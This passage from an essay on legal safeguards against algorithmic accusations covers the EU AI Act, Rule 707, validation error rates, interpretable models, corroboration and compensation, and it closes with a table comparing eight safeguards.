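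Lawyers may regard prompts as confidential because prompts can reveal strategy. The draft does not compel disclosure, but Lauwers warns that if a party withholds its prompts, "we may not admit the evidence". This is a good compromise, because the party that keeps its prompts secret risks losing the evidence. A similar rule for trade secrets would have ended many of the disputes over source code.

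### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on developers, before anyone is accused. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and helping authorities grant or reclaim essential public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, document how the systems work, build in automatic logs and achieve appropriate accuracy. Under the July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

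The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would create much of the material that an accused person needs, but the documentation goes mainly to regulators, and police systems are listed in a section of the EU's register that the public cannot see. The Act also excludes software for detecting financial fraud from its category for credit scoring, so the duties may not apply to a bank's fraud flag at all.

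Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand a clear explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it applies even when a human made the final decision. But EU or national law can restrict it, and its scope depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until December 2027. It also doesn't change who bears the burden of proof.

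The EU's new Product Liability Directive can shift the burden of proof to the maker. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

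This would be a good model for software that accuses people, but the directive mainly covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Losing a job, a benefit or one's liberty does not count by itself. Someone injured by a robot lawnmower therefore gets more help with proof than someone wrongly accused by a fraud program. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof in some other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

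### Notice, logs and access

Notice would have helped the people who were never told that the Dutch system SyRI had flagged them, and it would help defendants whose cases began with an undisclosed face search. It takes little more than a sentence in a letter or a warrant application. Fraud investigators and police resist it because it can reveal their methods or alert a suspect, and concerns from the Justice Department and others kept a notice requirement out of the 2025 text of Rule 707. Delaying notice until the arrest or the first demand for money would address most of that objection. The duty should also cover software that only supplied a lead. The redraft omits such software because prosecutors never offer the lead at trial.

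Logs address a different failure, an accusation that nobody can reconstruct because, for example, a detective's conversation with a chatbot went unrecorded. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026. The memorandum directs federal prosecutors investigating a company to consider whether its records allow a reliable account of how it used AI, including the human instructions and what the system did. It imposes no new duty to keep records, but it lists as a concern arrangements in which an AI provider stores no prompts or outputs. If the government expects this of companies, it has a weak excuse for keeping worse records of the AI it uses to accuse people.

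Storing text is cheap, but keeping an old model in working order costs more, and vendors will resist doing it for years. Privacy is a better objection, since logs may contain confidential information about witnesses and other people, but courts can seal the logs. The retention period matters more. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months, while Lindsey Hallinan challenged her breath-test case years after her plea. Logs should be kept for at least as long as the sentence, debt or right of appeal that depends on them.

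Access lets the defence use those records. It addresses the failure in Misra's trial, where the defence knew of a bug but lacked the documents to show how far it had spread. Vendors oppose access to protect trade secrets, and some prosecutors oppose it because it delays trials. The larger cost falls on defendants, who must pay an expert to test the program. A right of access is of little use to a person with an overworked public defender and no money for an expert. Public laboratories that keep working copies of common programs for the defence would spread that cost, since one set of tests can serve many cases.

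### Validation and interpretable models

Before an agency relies on a low error rate, someone has to run enough tests to establish it. A program with a false positive rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests on innocent people without a mistake. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000 tests for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

The fraud program described earlier needed a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for 95 per cent of its flags to be right. To show that it met this rate, its developer would have to test it on about 3,000 honest claimants without it wrongly flagging any of them. If the program behaves differently for seasonal workers, for example, the developer would also have to test it on 3,000 honest seasonal workers. Tests on similar cases are therefore expensive, and developers, laboratories and agencies that have already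 bought a program all have reasons to resist them. Independent testing costs even more, but a public body could do it once on behalf of all buyers.

Nobody can run 3,000 such tests on a chatbot's opinion that a man is a murderer, so that opinion should almost always fail under the redraft of Rule 707. That seems right, although the same chatbot's answer to a narrower question might pass.

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin propose a different safeguard. They want criminal courts to favour interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, and to make the government justify using anything else. They argue that simple models can be at least as accurate as opaque ones on the noisy records common in criminal justice, although judges often assume that opaque models are more accurate.

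Rudin and her colleagues used the Florida data from the dispute over COMPAS to build a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years if a person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A 19-year-old man with no record could see that the prediction was based only on his age and sex, and ask the judge whether that is a fair reason to imprison anyone. A defendant with a COMPAS score cannot make that argument as directly.

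Requiring interpretable models works well for risk scores and benefit flags, which use tables of facts. The requirement is harder to apply to face recognition and ordinary language, where the most capable systems are neural networks that nobody can follow step by step. Vendors that sell secret formulas would lose business, and fraud investigators would complain that claimants could learn how to avoid a flag. Interpretable models would also still need validation, because even a method simple enough to do on paper can be wrong, as Robodebt's averaging was.

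### Corroboration and the burden of proof

Independent corroboration is the best protection against a program that is accurate overall but wrong about most of the people it accuses. In the earlier example, the program flagged 1,800 fraudsters and 4,900 honest claimants. Suppose the agency then checks employers' weekly wage records, which show undeclared work for 90 per cent of these fraudsters and, through mix-ups, 1 per cent of the honest claimants. That leaves 1,620 fraudsters and 49 honest claimants, which raises the share of correct accusations from 27 to 97 per cent.

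If each check costs £50, the agency spends £335,000. It also fails to pursue 180 fraudsters, and if each owes £1,000, it loses another £180,000. In total, that is about £106 for each of the 4,851 honest people spared. Police and agencies with large caseloads will object to this expense, and corroboration is sometimes unavailable, as when a stranger's DNA is the only trace of a crime. A court could allow an exception when the program's tested error rate is very low and innocent explanations are implausible. The corroboration must also come from a separate source. For example, if the tax office copied an employer's figure into its file, that figure can't corroborate a flag based on the same file.

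Putting the burden on the proponent addresses cases like Cybercheck, where nobody knows whether the software works. The Justice Department opposes writing this burden into a special rule for AI, and the UK government fears that a general version would bring the courts to a standstill. The expense can also fall on weaker parties, such as a tenant who cannot afford an expert to support an AI analysis of her landlord's accounts. A court could reduce this expense by requiring full proof only when the other side disputes the output and the output is central to the case. Agencies and police would need to meet a similar burden outside court, where evidence rules mostly don't apply.

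### Hearings and compensation

None of these safeguards helps much if the penalty comes before a hearing, as it did for many people in Michigan and under Robodebt. Waiting for a hearing delays recovery, and some debtors will spend the money or disappear. Agencies that have just gained faster powers of recovery, such as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, are unlikely to welcome the delay. Where there is a real risk of losing the money, an agency could ask a tribunal for a temporary freeze that leaves the person enough to live on.

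Police often cannot offer a hearing before an arrest. The closest equivalent is a warrant application in which officers tell the judge about the software and its weaknesses, followed by a prompt hearing at which they must produce the independent evidence. Woodruff also needed a rule requiring the officer to withdraw the accusation as soon as the officer knew it was false.

Compensation comes too late to prevent the first error, but it gives an agency a financial reason to avoid the next one. On the figures above, an agency that had to pay more than £106 for each false demand would save money by checking first. Without that liability, honest claimants bear nearly all the cost of its mistakes. Governments resist paying, and US law often protects individual officers through qualified immunity. Agencies might also respond by pursuing less real fraud, although checking would be the cheapest way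 to avoid paying.

Vendors should share liability when they hide a known fault or exaggerate their accuracy. Otherwise the public pays for an error that only the vendor could have found. Vendors will reply that police ignored their warnings, as SoundThinking does in Williams's case, and sometimes they will be right. Courts could divide the damages more easily if contracts recorded those warnings and logs showed whether officers followed them.

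### Evidence that clears people

Strict safeguards can also exclude accurate evidence, including some that would help the accused. In 2022 The New York Times reported on Andrew Conlyn, whom Florida prosecutors had charged with killing a friend in a car crash. He said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview AI to identify the passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case. The evidence that mattered came from the passer-by, so a rule against convicting on a face match alone would not have excluded it.

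The danger is greater when the output itself is the defence. The redraft of Rule 707 does not distinguish between prosecutors and defendants, but they need to prove different things. Suppose the other evidence makes guilt 95 per cent likely, and a program's result is nine times more probable if the defendant is innocent than if he is guilty. The probability of guilt falls to 68 per cent, which should leave a jury in doubt. If the other evidence instead made guilt 50 per cent likely, an equally strong result against him would raise that only to 90 per cent, so a program can be good enough to prevent a conviction but too weak to support one.

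Judges could admit a defendant's AI evidence with less proof of reliability, while still requiring notice, logs and the chance to test it. Prosecutors would object that a defendant could run many programs and present only the favourable result. Requiring defendants to disclose every run would address this, and prosecutors should have to do the same.

The table compares the eight main safeguards, with the treatment each received in the May 2026 redraft of Rule 707.

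| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Likely opponents | In the redraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hidden flags and face searches | Possible warning to suspects | Police, fraud investigators | Yes, for trial evidence |
| Kept logs and versions | Accusations that nobody can reconstruct | Maintaining old versions, privacy | Vendors | As a factor |
| Defence access | Faults known only to the operator or vendor | Experts, delay | Vendors, some prosecutors | As a factor |
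| Independent validation on similar cases | Unknown or misleading error rates | Thousands of tests | Vendors, laboratories | As a factor |
| Independent corroboration | Lookalikes and low base rates | Staff time, some lost cases | Police, benefits agencies | No |
| Burden on the proponent | Software that nobody has shown to work | Experts, longer hearings | Justice Department, UK ministers | Yes, for AI evidence without an expert |
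| No penalty before a hearing | Money or liberty lost on an untested flag | Delay, some unrecovered debts | Benefits agencies | No |
| Compensation | Accusers who bear no cost for errors | Public money, some caution | Governments, vendors | No |
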